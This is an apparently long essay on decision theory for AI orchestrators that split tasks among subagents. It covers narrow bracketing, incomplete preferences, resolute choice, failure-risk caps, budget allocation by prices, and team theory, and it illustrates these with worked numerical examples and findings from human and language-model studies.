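All these results assume that the risks in different decisions are independent. If one event affects several decisions, deciding separately can go wrong even with constant risk aversion. Suppose two subagents, each with the r = 0.001 utility function, are offered bets on the same coin toss. One bet wins $110 on heads and loses $100 on tails, and the other does the opposite. Each subagent would refuse its bet, although the two bets together pay $10 for certain. Elga's two bets raise much the same problem for an agent with a range of probabilities, but here the probabilities are precise and the agent is only risk averse. Subagents following the rule that averages the expected and the worst payoff would also refuse both bets.

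Rabin and Weizsäcker observe that when gambles may be correlated, a narrow bracketer is safe only if it is risk-neutral. They present this as a restatement of a Dutch book theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Subagents working on the same task often depend on the same facts, such as whether a shared library works or whether the orchestrator understood the user, so their risks will often be correlated.

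One remedy is to combine decisions into larger groups. Ke and Zhang (2026), in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, model someone who divides several sources of income into brackets, finds the certainty equivalent of each bracket's total, and adds these up. They show that if the sources can be correlated, this person avoids dominated choices across a set of sources exactly when the whole set is in one bracket. (A risk-neutral person counts as having only one bracket, because the model uses the coarsest brackets that fit the person's preferences.) Merging brackets therefore makes dominated choices easier to avoid. Applied to delegation, this suggests giving correlated parts of a task to the same subagent, although less of the work would then run in parallel.

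The theorem also concerns money, or something like it that adds up across decisions. Finding the same fault twice is worth no more than finding it once, so the two subagents searching module A go wrong even if they are risk-neutral. Vorjohann (2023), in *Reference-dependent choice bracketing*, extends the analysis to goods that interact. Her narrow bracketer values each part as if all the others stayed at some familiar reference point, then adds up the results. In the fault search, if each subagent assumes the other is searching A, both will search B and find the fault only 40 per cent of the time, which is worse than if neither had considered the other.

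Vorjohann also points out that most models of narrow bracketing assume that one decision never limits the options in another, so they leave out shared budgets. That assumption fails when two subagents share an allowance of computing time.

The theorem guarantees that a bad pair of decisions exists, but it doesn't establish how often an agent will face one or how much the agent will lose. If the investor had $10,000 instead of $100, the same two gambles could cost her only about 2 cents, because the square-root curve is almost straight over changes this small relative to her wealth. An orchestrator with a smooth utility function and small stakes should likewise lose little by scoring subgoals separately.

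But wealth doesn't give this protection to someone who treats gains and losses differently, because their attitude changes at whatever point they count as zero, however wealthy they are. A local score has the same defect if it penalises a subagent more for falling short of its target than it rewards the subagent for exceeding it. The Tversky and Kahneman pair relies on this kind of change in attitude, and people make the mistake with real money at stakes of a few pounds.

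### How people do

Rabin and Weizsäcker tested the pair on 190 people, mostly students, at University College London. In the main version they divided the amounts by 100 and paid in pounds, so A was a sure gain of £2.40. They added gains to a £22 participation fee and subtracted losses from it. Other participants faced the same decisions without the payments, or with hypothetical amounts 100 times larger. A fourth group saw the totals for the four combinations and chose one. The researchers also gave the large hypothetical version to a representative sample of Americans, 1,292 of whom completed the survey.

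| Version | Participants | Chose A and D |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, small stakes, paid | 53 | 28% |
| Laboratory, small stakes, unpaid | 44 | 34% |
| Laboratory, large hypothetical stakes | 48 | 54% |
| Laboratory, small stakes, paid, totals shown | 45 | 0% |
| Survey, large hypothetical stakes | 88 | 66% |
| Survey, large hypothetical stakes, totals shown | 86 | 6% |

Paying people made little difference, but showing them the combined payoffs almost eliminated the mistake. People made it even though they had seen both decisions side by side and been told to examine both before choosing, so they apparently needed somebody to add up the payoffs for them. If subagents are at all similar, sending each one a full list of the others' decisions may achieve less than having the orchestrator work out the combined results.

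Showing respondents the totals did not always help so much. In another pair of decisions in the survey, the first choice was between nothing and an even chance of losing $500 or winning $600. The second was between losing $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Refusing the first gamble and accepting the second gives an even chance of losing $1,000 or breaking even. This is dominated by the opposite choices, which give an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $100. Half the respondents chose the dominated combination when they saw the decisions separately, and 29 per cent still chose it when they saw the totals. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation.

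They also fitted a statistical model to the survey, assuming that everyone has the same utility function and brackets either narrowly or broadly. It classed about 89 per cent of people as narrow bracketers, and neither education nor mathematical skill made a significant difference. With the estimated preferences, a typical respondent could lose $183 in a single pair of decisions with payoffs between −$1,550 and $2,500. A common utility function is a strong assumption, but even without it, people who bracket broadly and prefer more money could account for at most a third of the choices in the two survey groups where the researchers could make the comparison.

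Ellis and Freeman object that this design can show that people fail to bracket broadly, but not that they bracket narrowly, and that it reveals nothing about how people who avoid A and D bracket. They ran three experiments in which participants divided a budget in each part of a larger decision. One concerned investments and another concerned sharing money with other people. In the third, participants shopped for fictitious goods and were told how much each bundle was worth, so unusual tastes couldn't explain a poor choice.

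Ellis and Freeman classified 73 per cent of participants as narrow bracketers, 14 per cent as broad bracketers and 5 per cent as something in between. The narrow share is lower than Rabin and Weizsäcker's 89 per cent, but the broad share is close to their 11 per cent. Because so few people fell in between, Ellis and Freeman suggest that narrow bracketing may be a rule of thumb that people either use or don't.

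### Language models

No published study seems to have tested language models on the paired gambles, either with one model making both decisions or with two instances making one each. The closest evidence comes from studies of single decisions.

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put classic psychology questions to twelve models from four companies. In one question they draw on, by Kahneman and Tversky, a person first receives $1,000 and then chooses between a sure $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. In a second version, the person receives $2,000 and then chooses between losing $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. The final amounts are identical, but most people take the sure option in the first version and gamble in the second, as if the money they had just received did not count. Of the six questions about preferences, Claude 3 Opus gave the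 typical human answer to four, and the older Claude 2 to one.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results may not hold for the systems orchestrators use now. Bini and colleagues also found that telling a model to act as a rational investor who follows expected utility theory made its answers modestly more rational. Rabin and Weizsäcker's theorem implies that this instruction alone could not protect instances that decide separately, because it doesn't specify a utility function.

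Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, collected 11,519 risky choices from six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the models had no extra information about the options, they chose the safe one 27 to 79 percentage points less often if the wording mentioned losses instead of gains. The gap was smaller in every model when the models could read two cards of extra information, though the researchers caution that a change in prompt format may explain part of the drop.

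This is the same shift in attitude that leads people to choose A and D. If an orchestrator sent the first decision to one instance and the second to another, and both behaved like these models, they would probably produce the dominated combination. But a model given explicit odds and amounts might well calculate the expected values. It would then choose B, which is worth $250 on average against $240 for A, and would avoid the dominated combination whatever it chose in the second decision.

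## Which rules for valuing a whole plan can separate subagents follow?

An agent that doesn't add up the values of a plan's parts needs some other rule for ranking whole plans. A subagent can help follow that rule only if it knows enough about the rest of the plan. Incomplete preferences, resolute choice and a cap on the chance of failure all depart from expected utility theory, but they differ a great deal in how much a subagent has to know.

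### Incomplete preferences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes Kay, whose preferences violate the completeness axiom. She can't rank a six-day beach holiday with her children against a two-month painting course, and she still can't when the holiday is extended to seven days. Philosophers call this a preferential gap rather than indifference, because if she had found the original two options equally good, she would prefer the holiday with the extra day to the course.

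Kay prefers the seven-day holiday (A) to the six-day holiday (A−) but can't compare the course (B) with either. Suppose she has booked A, and an orchestrator manages her bookings through two subagents. The first gets an offer to exchange A for B and accepts, since Kay doesn't prefer A to B. The second then gets an offer to exchange B for A− and accepts, since she doesn't prefer B to A−. Kay has lost a day at the beach and gained nothing, although neither swap went against her preferences.

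One person can make the same mistake alone. In an example by the philosopher John Broome, Abraham can't rank obeying God's command to sacrifice his son against saving his son's life. He sets out for the mountain and turns back at its foot, which is worse than never having left, because his son no longer trusts him. But Abraham knows that he could have stayed at home, while Kay's second subagent may have no record that she ever had a seven-day holiday.

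The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes that an agent with incomplete preferences should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. The first subagent turned down A, so the second must refuse A− and keep B. To follow the rule, the second subagent needs only a message such as "seven-day holiday already turned down", which doesn't have to say who turned the holiday down or why.

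The message can stay short even after a long series of swaps, because it needs to list only the refused options that no other refused option beats. Anything worse than A− is also worse than A, so a message that lists A can leave out A−. In Kay's case, that means at most one holiday and one course.

Thornley also argues that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences. Suppose a subagent can always keep what it holds, and the second subagent holds B and is offered an option C. If Kay prefers C to B, but the rule forbids C because she prefers A to C, then by transitivity she prefers A to B, and the first subagent should never have made its swap.

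When a subagent can't keep what it holds, the argument also requires the agent to know which offers are coming and to predict its own later choices. If the first subagent gives up A for a travel voucher without knowing that the voucher will buy only five or six days at the beach, the rule forbids everything the second subagent could choose. So the second subagent has to know what came before it, and the first sometimes has to know what comes next.

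Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives a formal version called Dynamic Strong Maximality. A plan is permissible at a given point if it meets two conditions:

- It is acceptable among the plans still available. Petersen first eliminates every plan that is worse than another, and then every plan that the agent finds exactly as good as an eliminated one.
- No other plan that is acceptable now was more choiceworthy earlier.

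When the second subagent holds B, both B and A− meet the first condition, because Kay has no preference between them. But only B of the two was acceptable at the start, when A was available and better than A−, so the second condition selects B. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never ends up with a plan worse than another it could have had, even when chance affects the outcome.

The proof for chancy cases assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same, so a group of subagents must all have the same preferences, with gaps in the same places. The second condition also requires some agent, presumably the orchestrator, to compare the plans at the start. That agent can then tell the second subagent not to accept six days.

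Gustafsson rejects this kind of remedy. By the time of the second offer, the seven-day holiday is gone, and he thinks its loss is a sunk cost that shouldn't affect a choice between the remaining options. He thinks the mistake was giving up A when that could lead to A−. An agent that follows this advice doesn't need to remember its refusals, but it has to be cautious, and Gustafsson shows how somebody could exploit its caution.

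Suppose Kay holds the seven-day holiday and knows that she will get up to four offers, in this order, and that accepting any of them ends the series:

1. A six-day holiday.
2. A five-day holiday.
3. The two-month course.
4. A slightly shorter course.

She can't rank any of the holidays against either course. If she reaches the last offer, she might keep her seven days or take the shorter course. At the third offer she therefore takes the full course, because refusing it might leave her with the shorter one and couldn't get her anything she prefers. At the second offer she chooses between five days and the full course she expects to take next, and she might choose either. So at the first offer she accepts six days to avoid the risk of ending up with five, even though she could have kept all seven by refusing every offer.

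Four cautious subagents, each handling one offer without knowing what the others had refused, would reason in the same way. Thornley's rule doesn't forbid the first subagent to accept six days, since nobody has refused anything yet, but it removes the reason for accepting. Once six days have been refused, the second subagent can't accept five, and once the full course has been refused, the fourth can't accept the shorter one. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to either seven days or the full course, and Kay doesn't prefer six days to either. The first subagent can safely refuse if it knows that the others will hear about earlier refusals and follow the rule. So even if Gustafsson is right that a rational person would ignore options that are gone, an orchestrator has a good reason to make its subagents consider them. Doing so protects Kay from losing a day for nothing and never requires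 a subagent to choose against her preferences.

### When the subagents act at the same time

A list of refusals helps only a subagent that acts after somebody has refused something. In the discussion of the article, Petersen describes an agent that picks one item from each of two pairs. The difficulty arises when two subagents split these choices. One chooses between a six-day holiday and a nine-week course for Kay, and the other between a seven-day holiday and an eight-week course. Kay will get both things they choose.

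If the first subagent picks the six-day holiday and the second picks the eight-week course, Kay could have had both a longer holiday and a longer course. If the subagents had worked in sequence, the second would have learned that the first had refused nine weeks, and Thornley's rule would have stopped it from choosing eight. If they work in parallel, the second can't learn this before it chooses.

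The orchestrator can still prevent the loss by giving both subagents the same tie-breaker in advance, such as "if in doubt, choose the holiday". Kay then gets two holidays, and no other combination is better by her own preferences. But the subagents behave as if she preferred any holiday to any course. Parallel work therefore pushes the system towards a complete ranking, at least for one task.

This resembles an objection that John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made to Petersen's rule. He argued that an agent following it picks a plan at the outset and from then on acts as though its preferences were complete. Petersen replied that the choice doesn't reveal a lasting preference, because an agent that picks the course over the holiday today might pick the holiday if it faced the same options again. The orchestrator's tie-breaker is also temporary, since the orchestrator could tell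 the subagents to favour courses next time.

Wentworth and David Lorell had gone further in *Why Not Subagents?* and claimed that incomplete preferences imply a dominated strategy. (Their "subagents" are competing sets of preferences within one agent, not separate instances.) Petersen's theorems show that this is false of an agent that follows the rule. Petersen also finds that a long series of choices never fills in the gaps in the agent's preferences if no new options appear. If new options do appear, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how much the gaps are filled.

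### Sticking to the plan

Remembering refusals doesn't help an agent that violates the independence axiom, because it may later face an offer that it prefers to what it holds. The chooser in the Allais puzzle, for example, prefers L3, a 33 percent chance of $2,500, to L4, a 34 percent chance of $2,400. Suppose he holds L3, and somebody checks his ticket number before telling him the result. If the number is above 34, he gets nothing. If it is 34 or below, he may exchange his ticket, which now has a 33 in 34 chance of winning $2,500, for a certain $2,400.

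At that point he would rather have the certain money. But a plan to make the exchange amounts to L4, which he likes less than L3. Gustafsson's money pump for independence uses this conflict. Before the draw, the exploiter offers to cancel the later exchange for a small fee. The chooser expects to make the exchange if he can, so he pays the fee to get L3 instead of L4. He could have had L3 without paying if he had planned to refuse the exchange and then refused it.

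The philosopher Edward McClennen called this last policy resolute choice. A resolute agent picks the plan that is best at the outset and carries it out, even if it wouldn't have chosen the later steps on their own. *Connections*, a chapter of McClennen's 1990 book on dynamic choice, describes the approach as a solution for agents whose evaluations don't fit expected utility theory.

If a subagent handles the exchange, it only needs to be told to refuse. It doesn't have to know about the 66 losing tickets, although they are the reason for the instruction. A subagent that considered only its own result would accept, because it would prefer 2,400 dollars for certain.

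Gustafsson argues that resolute choice seems plausible only until somebody explains how it works. He distinguishes six versions and rejects them all:

| Version | What happens when the agent adopts a plan | Gustafsson's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | It follows the plan while preferring to deviate | Acting against one's own overall preference is irrational |
| Revision | Its preferences change to favour the plan | If it has to give up its old preferences to avoid a loss, they still seem irrational |
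| Constraint | It can no longer deviate | People who adopt a plan are still able to break it |
| Second-order | A preference for being steadfast outweighs its other preferences | Its overall preferences should already include this one |
| Fine-grained | Keeping to the plan counts as part of the outcome | A past decision is no reason to care about the plan for its own sake |
| Conservative | It follows the plan unless it prefers not to | If it has no preference either way, deviating isn't irrational |

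Kay could avoid her loss with the conservative version, because she never prefers the six-day holiday to the course. The Allais chooser couldn't avoid his, because he prefers the certain $2,400 when he is offered it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard reply to objections like Gustafsson's, which is that they judge rationality one choice at a time. McClennen and David Gauthier hold that a rational agent follows whichever way of deliberating serves it best overall, even when this recommends an act that wouldn't be best on its own. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle is the usual test case. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You don't have to drink it to keep the money.

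Someone who always does what is best at the moment knows that he won't drink the toxin once he has been paid. So he can't form the intention, and he gets nothing. A resolute person can form it and ends up with a million dollars and a day's illness. Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to drink the toxin once the money is in the bank.

An orchestrator may not need to settle this argument. Gustafsson's objections concern a single agent that adopts a plan and is later tempted to abandon it, but a subagent isn't tempted if it has been told to refuse the exchange and cares only about following instructions. Giving it that instruction is closer to what Odysseus did than to resolute choice. He wanted to hear the Sirens sing, so he had his companions tie him to the mast and told them to resist his attempts to get free. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats his approach as a separate strategy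 that takes away a person's power to change course later.

An instruction commits the orchestrator in this way only if the orchestrator can't change it. Suppose the orchestrator has the Allais preferences and learns, before the exchange, that the ticket number is 34 or below. It will now want the certain 2,400 dollars. If it can still reach the subagent, and the subagent obeys the most recent message, the original instruction has no effect. Odysseus's companions were useful because they disobeyed his later order to untie him. So the orchestrator must either be resolute itself or send out a subagent that it can't contact until the job is done.

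Gustafsson also answers commitments of this kind, arguing that the power to bind oneself is an option the original decision problem didn't include. Somebody could add that option and charge for it, and at a high enough price the agent would be exploitable again. An orchestrator can usually make the commitment by adding a sentence to a prompt, so the protection is good in practice. It is less convincing as a defence of the Allais preferences, because it works by keeping the later choice away from anyone who has those preferences.

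Fixed instructions also go wrong when circumstances change. If the exchange turns out to offer 2,600 dollars instead of 2,400, refusing it is a mistake on any view of risk, since a 34 per cent chance of 2,600 is better than a 33 per cent chance of 2,500. The orchestrator could instead work out beforehand the smallest sum the subagent should accept, and send it that number. This is the sum x for which a 34 per cent chance of x is exactly as good as L3. The subagent couldn't work out x from its own choice alone, because x depends on how the chooser feels about a gamble that he will probably lose.

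### A cap on the chance of failure

Suppose an orchestrator chooses the plan with the highest expected payoff among those with at most a 5 per cent chance of failing completely. It has a safe plan that earns 100 for certain and a risky one that earns 150 if it succeeds but has a 6 per cent chance of failing completely and earning nothing. The risky plan has the higher expected payoff, 141, but its chance of failure is above the 5 per cent limit, so the orchestrator chooses the safe plan.

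A third option is to toss a fair coin, then carry out the risky plan on heads and the safe plan on tails. This fails 3 per cent of the time, which is within the cap. Its expected payoff is 120.5, so the orchestrator prefers it to the safe plan.

These preferences violate independence. Mixing the risky plan with the safe plan at even odds gives the coin toss, and mixing the safe plan with itself gives the safe plan. Under independence, an agent that prefers the safe plan to the risky one must therefore also prefer the safe plan to the coin toss. An expected utility maximiser that regarded failure as very bad would have both preferences, because it would value the coin toss halfway between the two plans.

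An agent with a cap also has to be resolute. If the coin lands heads, the remaining work has a 6 per cent risk. A subagent that takes over after the toss and knows about the cap but not the coin will switch to the safe plan. The orchestrator wanted the gamble, but it then earns 100 whichever way the coin lands.

Dividing the cap among several subagents is harder. Take a plan with three parts that fails if any part fails, and suppose that the risks are independent. If each subagent keeps its own part to a 5 per cent risk, the chance that the whole plan fails is

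1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 14.3 per cent.

To keep the total at 5 per cent, each subagent has to keep its own risk to about 1.7 per cent. These equal budgets enforce the cap, but they also reject plans that it allows. If the three parts have risks of 4, 0.4 and 0.4 per cent, the total is

1 − 0.96 × 0.996 × 0.996 = 4.8 per cent.

The first subagent would refuse to proceed because 4 per cent is more than twice its budget, even though the whole plan is within the limit.

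The right budgets also depend on how the risks are related. If three parts each have a 5 per cent risk of failure, the chance that at least one fails is 5 per cent if they always fail together, perhaps because they all rely on the same library, and 15 per cent if no two ever fail at once. An orchestrator without information about these connections can still keep the total risk within 5 per cent by handing out budgets that sum to 5 per cent, because the total risk is never more than the sum of the separate risks. However, it may then reject more good plans.

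Unequal budgets would solve the problem if the orchestrator knew which part should get the largest. Suppose each part can be done by a fast method with a 4 per cent risk or a careful method with a 0.4 per cent risk, and the risks are again independent. If one part uses the fast method, the total risk is 4.8 per cent. If two do, it is 8.2 per cent. So each subagent may use the fast method only if neither of the others does. The better permitted option for one part therefore depends on the rest of the plan, as with Weirich's gloves.

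Suppose the fast method would save two hours on the first part, nine on the second and three on the third. The orchestrator should allow it for the second part, but no subagent can tell this just from the hours it would save on its own part. If whichever subagent asks first gets the allowance, the plan stays under the cap but may save only two hours.

When the parts come one after another, the orchestrator can enforce the cap by telling each subagent how much risk is left. If the first part used the fast method and succeeded, the remaining parts may together add a risk of at most 1 − 0.95/0.96, or about 1 per cent. This message is as short as Kay's about the holiday, but it only keeps the plan within the limit. It doesn't show whether the first part was the best place to take the risk.

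Without a balance, each subagent might apply the full 5 per cent cap to the work still ahead and expect the later parts to use the careful method. All three would then choose the fast method, and the plan's risk, measured from the start, would be 11.5 per cent. Gustafsson's view of sunk costs supports these subagents, because a part that has already succeeded can no longer fail. But if the cap is meant to cover the whole plan, the orchestrator has to count the risks already taken.

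The orchestrator could collect the three estimates of time saved at the start and choose well which subagent gets the fast method, but that choice may later turn out to be wrong. If the second subagent discovers that its fast method has a 6 per cent risk, the allowance should go to the third part, which may already be half finished by the careful method. Subagents with incomplete preferences need only a short list of refusals when they work in sequence, or a shared tie-breaker when they work in parallel. The Allais chooser needs a plan fixed in advance that nobody reopens. To make the best use of a failure cap, an orchestrator has to keep comparing the parts as long as its estimates keep changing.

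## When can local scores stand in for the value of the whole plan?

An orchestrator that divides one risk allowance among several subagents has much the same problem as a household that divides one income among its needs. In 1957 the economist Robert Strotz described a two-step way to handle it. The household first decides how much to spend on each category, such as food, clothing and housing. It then spends each allotment as well as it can, without looking again at what it buys in the other categories. An orchestrator does something close to this when it divides computing time among subagents.

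*Budgeting, Decentralization, and Aggregation* (Blackorby, Primont and Russell, 1975) treats deciding the size of an allotment separately from spending it well, because the two steps require different conditions. Spending the allotment well is the easier step.

### Dividing a budget

A household can spend every allotment correctly, knowing only the prices within that category, exactly when it values a plan as

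V = F(f1(x1), f2(x2), ..., fn(xn)),

where each f is a score for one category and F rises whenever one of the scores does. Economists call this weak separability, and it is the same idea as separability across parts. F doesn't have to be a sum. Suppose a project is worth

f1 × f2 + f3,

where f1 scores the research, f2 the writing and f3 a data set that people will use on its own. As long as the writing is worth something, better research makes a better project, so a research subagent can simply aim for the highest f1 that its allotment will buy.

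Setting the allotment is harder. An extra point for research adds 2 to the project's value if the writing scores 2, and 5 if the writing scores 5. So the orchestrator can't decide whether to move computing time from the data set to the research without knowing how good the writing will be. Under an additive valuation, this trade-off would not depend on the writing.

Anyone with reasonably well-behaved preferences can in principle work out the right allotment for each category, but perhaps only by solving the whole problem first, which defeats the purpose of dividing it. In 1959 the economist W. M. Gorman asked when a household could set these allotments knowing only its total budget and one price index for each category. He found only two cases in which a household with a weakly separable valuation could do so.

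In one case, the best mix of actions within each category is the same for every size of budget. Suppose that each research finding takes two searches, at 1 unit of computing time each, and one long reading, at 3 units. A finding then always takes 5 units, and the orchestrator doesn't need separate times for searches and readings to set the research allotment. Now suppose that searches produce the first ten findings and only readings produce any more. If readings start to take longer, that greatly affects a large research budget but not a small one. No single figure for time per finding then works for every budget, so the orchestrator has to look at the details of the research before it can set the allotment.

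In the other case, V is additive, and the best result that a category can get from a budget y has the form

g(y/P) + A,

where g is an increasing function and P is the category's price index. A can depend on the individual prices in a complicated way, but it does not depend on y. Moving computing time between categories leaves every A unchanged, so the orchestrator can ignore these terms when it sets the allotments. Blackorby, Nissen and colleagues (1970), in *Homothetic Separability and Consumer Budgeting*, supplied a procedure for calculating allotments, which Gorman had not done.

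When the parts come in a fixed order, one-way separability, such as Weirich's separability of the future from the past, is enough for some purposes. The household can then spend its remaining money correctly by looking only at the remaining prices.

Blackorby and colleagues also describe a weaker structure in which this fails. Clothes and shelter both keep people warm, but people also value shelter for itself, and providing warmth doesn't use it up. The household then can't calculate a price of warmth for setting its budget, and it can't choose clothes well without knowing what it will spend on shelter. A test suite that one subagent writes and all the others rely on is similar to shelter.

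### A price for computing time

Suppose two subagents share 100 units of computing time. The first produces 3√x from x units, the second produces 4√x, and the value of the plan is the sum. If the first subagent gets x units, the total is

3√x + 4√(100 − x).

This is highest when one more unit would add the same amount in either place:

3/(2√x) = 4/(2√(100 − x)).

So √(100 − x) is 4/3 of √x. Squaring both sides gives 100 − x = 16x/9, so x = 36. The first subagent gets 36 units and the second gets 64. The plan is then worth 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50, and an extra unit would add about 0.25 whether it went to the first subagent (3/12) or the second (4/16).

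The orchestrator can get the same split by charging 0.25 per unit and telling each subagent to maximise its output minus this charge. The first subagent maximises 3√x − 0.25x, which is highest when 3/(2√x) = 0.25, so it requests 36 units. The second maximises 4√x − 0.25x and requests 64. Neither needs information about the other's work, because the price already reflects the value of computing time in that work.

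An orchestrator that doesn't know the two curves can find the price by trial and error. At 0.20 the subagents ask for about 56 and 100 units, which is too much, so the orchestrator raises the price. At 0.30 they ask for 25 and about 44, which is too little, so it lowers the price. The economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner discussed such procedures as a way for a socialist planning board to imitate a market.

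Waiting for the price to settle takes many rounds of messages. In *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, Groves and Radner (1972) studied how well a group of enterprises could do with only one round. A resource manager announces a price, each enterprise replies with a demand, and then everyone has to act. If output is a quadratic function of the inputs and the uncertainties are independent, this single exchange does as well as having every enterprise send the resource manager complete information about its production. It does worse than full communication among all the managers, but the percentage loss shrinks towards zero as the number of enterprises grows.

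However, the best decisions after one exchange do not maximise each enterprise's profit at any common price. The managers do better if they treat the price as information and follow rules designed for the whole group. Groves and Radner suggest picturing each manager as a computer that an engineer programs to get the best total output. This is also a fairly good description of a subagent.

Prices work in these examples because returns diminish smoothly. Suppose each of two subagents has an all-or-nothing task that needs 60 units and is worth 12. There are still only 100 units, so the best plan is to do one task. Both subagents request their 60 units if the price is below 0.20 per unit, and neither does if it is higher. At exactly 0.20 both are indifferent, and if each tosses a coin, they make the same choice half the time. The orchestrator therefore has to pick one of them, although it doesn't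 matter which.

That example depends on a tie, but prices can also fail without one. Suppose one task needs 60 units and is worth 12, while two smaller tasks need 50 units each and are worth 9 each. The best plan is to do the two smaller tasks, which are worth 18 together. They are worth 0.18 per unit, so the price can't be higher than that. But the large task is worth 0.20 per unit, so its subagent will also request its 60 units, and the three requests will total 160. The orchestrator could add a surcharge for requests above 50 units, but it would only know to do so after comparing the combinations itself.

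In *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems*, Varaiya (1972) observed that most schemes that use prices to split up a large problem impose stringent convexity conditions, which rule out all-or-nothing tasks. Some newer schemes relaxed these conditions but required the agents to exchange more information.

Current work still relies on convexity, but it applies prices to more kinds of constraint. *Team Problems and Stochastic Programming* (Evstigneev, Vanaei and Zhitlukhin, 2025) prices limits on what agents know as well as material limits. An agent that can't tell two situations apart has to do the same thing in both. The paper writes this requirement as a constraint and proves that a suitable set of prices can replace it. With these prices in place, even a planner who could see everything would do no better than the best plan the agents can carry out with the information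 they have.

Their theorem doesn't require the objective to be additive across agents or an expected value. For example, it covers Harry Markowitz's rule for choosing investments, which weighs the average return against its variance and generally violates the independence axiom. If the objective is an expected value, the charges also divide the problem into a separate one for each situation that might arise. Someone must still choose all the agents' actions together within each situation, unless the objective is also additive across agents. So the charges make the joint problem easier to solve but don't necessarily give each subagent a separate problem.

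### What each part adds

In the search for the fault, the two subagents interact directly rather than through a shared budget. Putting a price on searching module A wouldn't help them much, because the first search of A is valuable but a second adds nothing. The orchestrator could score each subagent by its marginal contribution D, which is the value of the plan with its part minus the value without it. If the other subagent searches A, D is 0 for searching A and 0.4 for searching B, so a subagent scored this way searches B, even though the fault is more likely to be in A.

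The computer scientists David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed rewards of this kind for large groups of learning agents. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, they call one version the "wonderful life utility" because it compares what happened with what would have happened if the agent had never existed. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* gives a more general form, which allows anything the agent's choice does not affect to be subtracted from V. Any action that raises the agent's score then raises V by the same amount, even if V is not separable.

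Scoring every subagent by the full value of the plan would also align its score with V, but the score would be hard to learn from. Suppose 100 subagents each contribute to a total, and each contribution varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The other 99 contributions together have a standard deviation of about 10, so a subagent would struggle to detect an improvement of 1 in its own. Subtracting what the others would have achieved without it removes this noise completely if the contributions add up, and may remove much of it if they don't. In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, the wonderful life utility, a score of this kind, is usually far easier to learn from than the team's score, although in general no reward can be both perfectly aligned with the whole and perfectly easy to learn from for every agent.

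Marginal contributions also correct local scores that leave out the harm one subagent does to another. Suppose two subagents use an online service that slows down under load, so that each request is worth 12 minus the total number of requests. If each subagent counts only the value of its own requests, each sends 4, and the plan is worth 8 × (12 − 8) = 32. Six requests would be worth 6 × (12 − 6) = 36. If each subagent is scored by D and expects the other to send 3, it also sends 3, because D subtracts the value the other loses when the service slows down.

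Xu, Parisini and Malikopoulos (2025), in *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?*, study a broad class of problems like this, including vehicles that share congested roads. They establish when members who pursue their own objectives will reach the team's best plan, and they bound how far the result can be from that plan otherwise. They also show how a leader can adjust the members' objectives after learning from experience how the members respond. An orchestrator would be doing roughly the same thing if it rewrote its subagents' instructions after seeing how they behaved, although the model leaves out uncertainty.

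These scores don't necessarily add up to the value of the plan. When both subagents search A, the plan is worth 0.6, but each subagent's marginal contribution is 0 because the other would have found the fault anyway. To calculate the scores, someone also has to evaluate the plan with and without each part, so the scores still depend on judging the plan as a whole.

A subagent can use marginal contribution to guide its choice only if it also knows or correctly predicts what the other will do. Otherwise both may go to B, each expecting the other to search A. Feedback doesn't necessarily help. If each learns that the other has just searched A and both switch, they meet again at B, and they could keep switching together indefinitely.

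Suppose a subagent thinks the other subagent will search A with probability q. Searching A then adds 0.6 × (1 − q) to the chance of finding the fault, and searching B adds 0.4 × q, so searching B is better only if q is above 0.6. Two identical instances with the same prompt and no way to tell themselves apart do best if each chooses at random, searching A with probability 0.6. They then find the fault 76 per cent of the time, whereas they always find it if the orchestrator assigns each a different module.

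### Teams

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed team theory for groups whose members have the same goal and the same initial beliefs but see different things, and who act without pooling what they see. Somebody chooses a rule for each member in advance, picking the rules together to give the whole team the best expected result. Each rule specifies what the member should do for each thing it might observe.

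*Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* (Arrow, 1982) gives an example in which several managers each control one resource. Each unit of the joint product takes one unit of every resource, so output equals the smallest contribution and anything contributed beyond that is wasted. Each resource also has another, less valuable use. A manager knows how much of his own resource he has, but not how much the others have. Arrow proves that the best rule is for each manager to contribute everything he has, up to a ceiling that is the same for all managers.

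Suppose, to use invented numbers, that two managers each have a supply equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and that a unit of either resource is worth 0.2 in its other use. Raising the ceiling slightly produces more output only if both managers have more than the ceiling, but it loses 0.2 per unit for each manager who does. At a ceiling of 60, each manager has more than that with probability 0.4, so the expected gain per unit is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the expected loss is 2 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16. Raising the ceiling is worthwhile only below 60, so the best ceiling is 60.

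| What both managers do | Average gain over contributing nothing |
|---|---|
| Contribute everything | 13.3 |
| Contribute up to 80 | 13.9 |
| Contribute up to 60 | 14.4 |
| Contribute the smaller of the two supplies | 20 |

The last row requires each manager to know the other's supply. If they follow a rule based only on their own supplies, they get 72 per cent of the possible gain. The valuation is not separable across parts, because how much one manager should contribute depends on how much the other does. So delegation requires some local guide to action, such as a ceiling, a price or a score, but it doesn't require the value of the whole plan to be separable. The guide doesn't have to measure what a part is worth either. A manager only has to stop at 60, because whoever chose that number already did the reasoning about the joint output.

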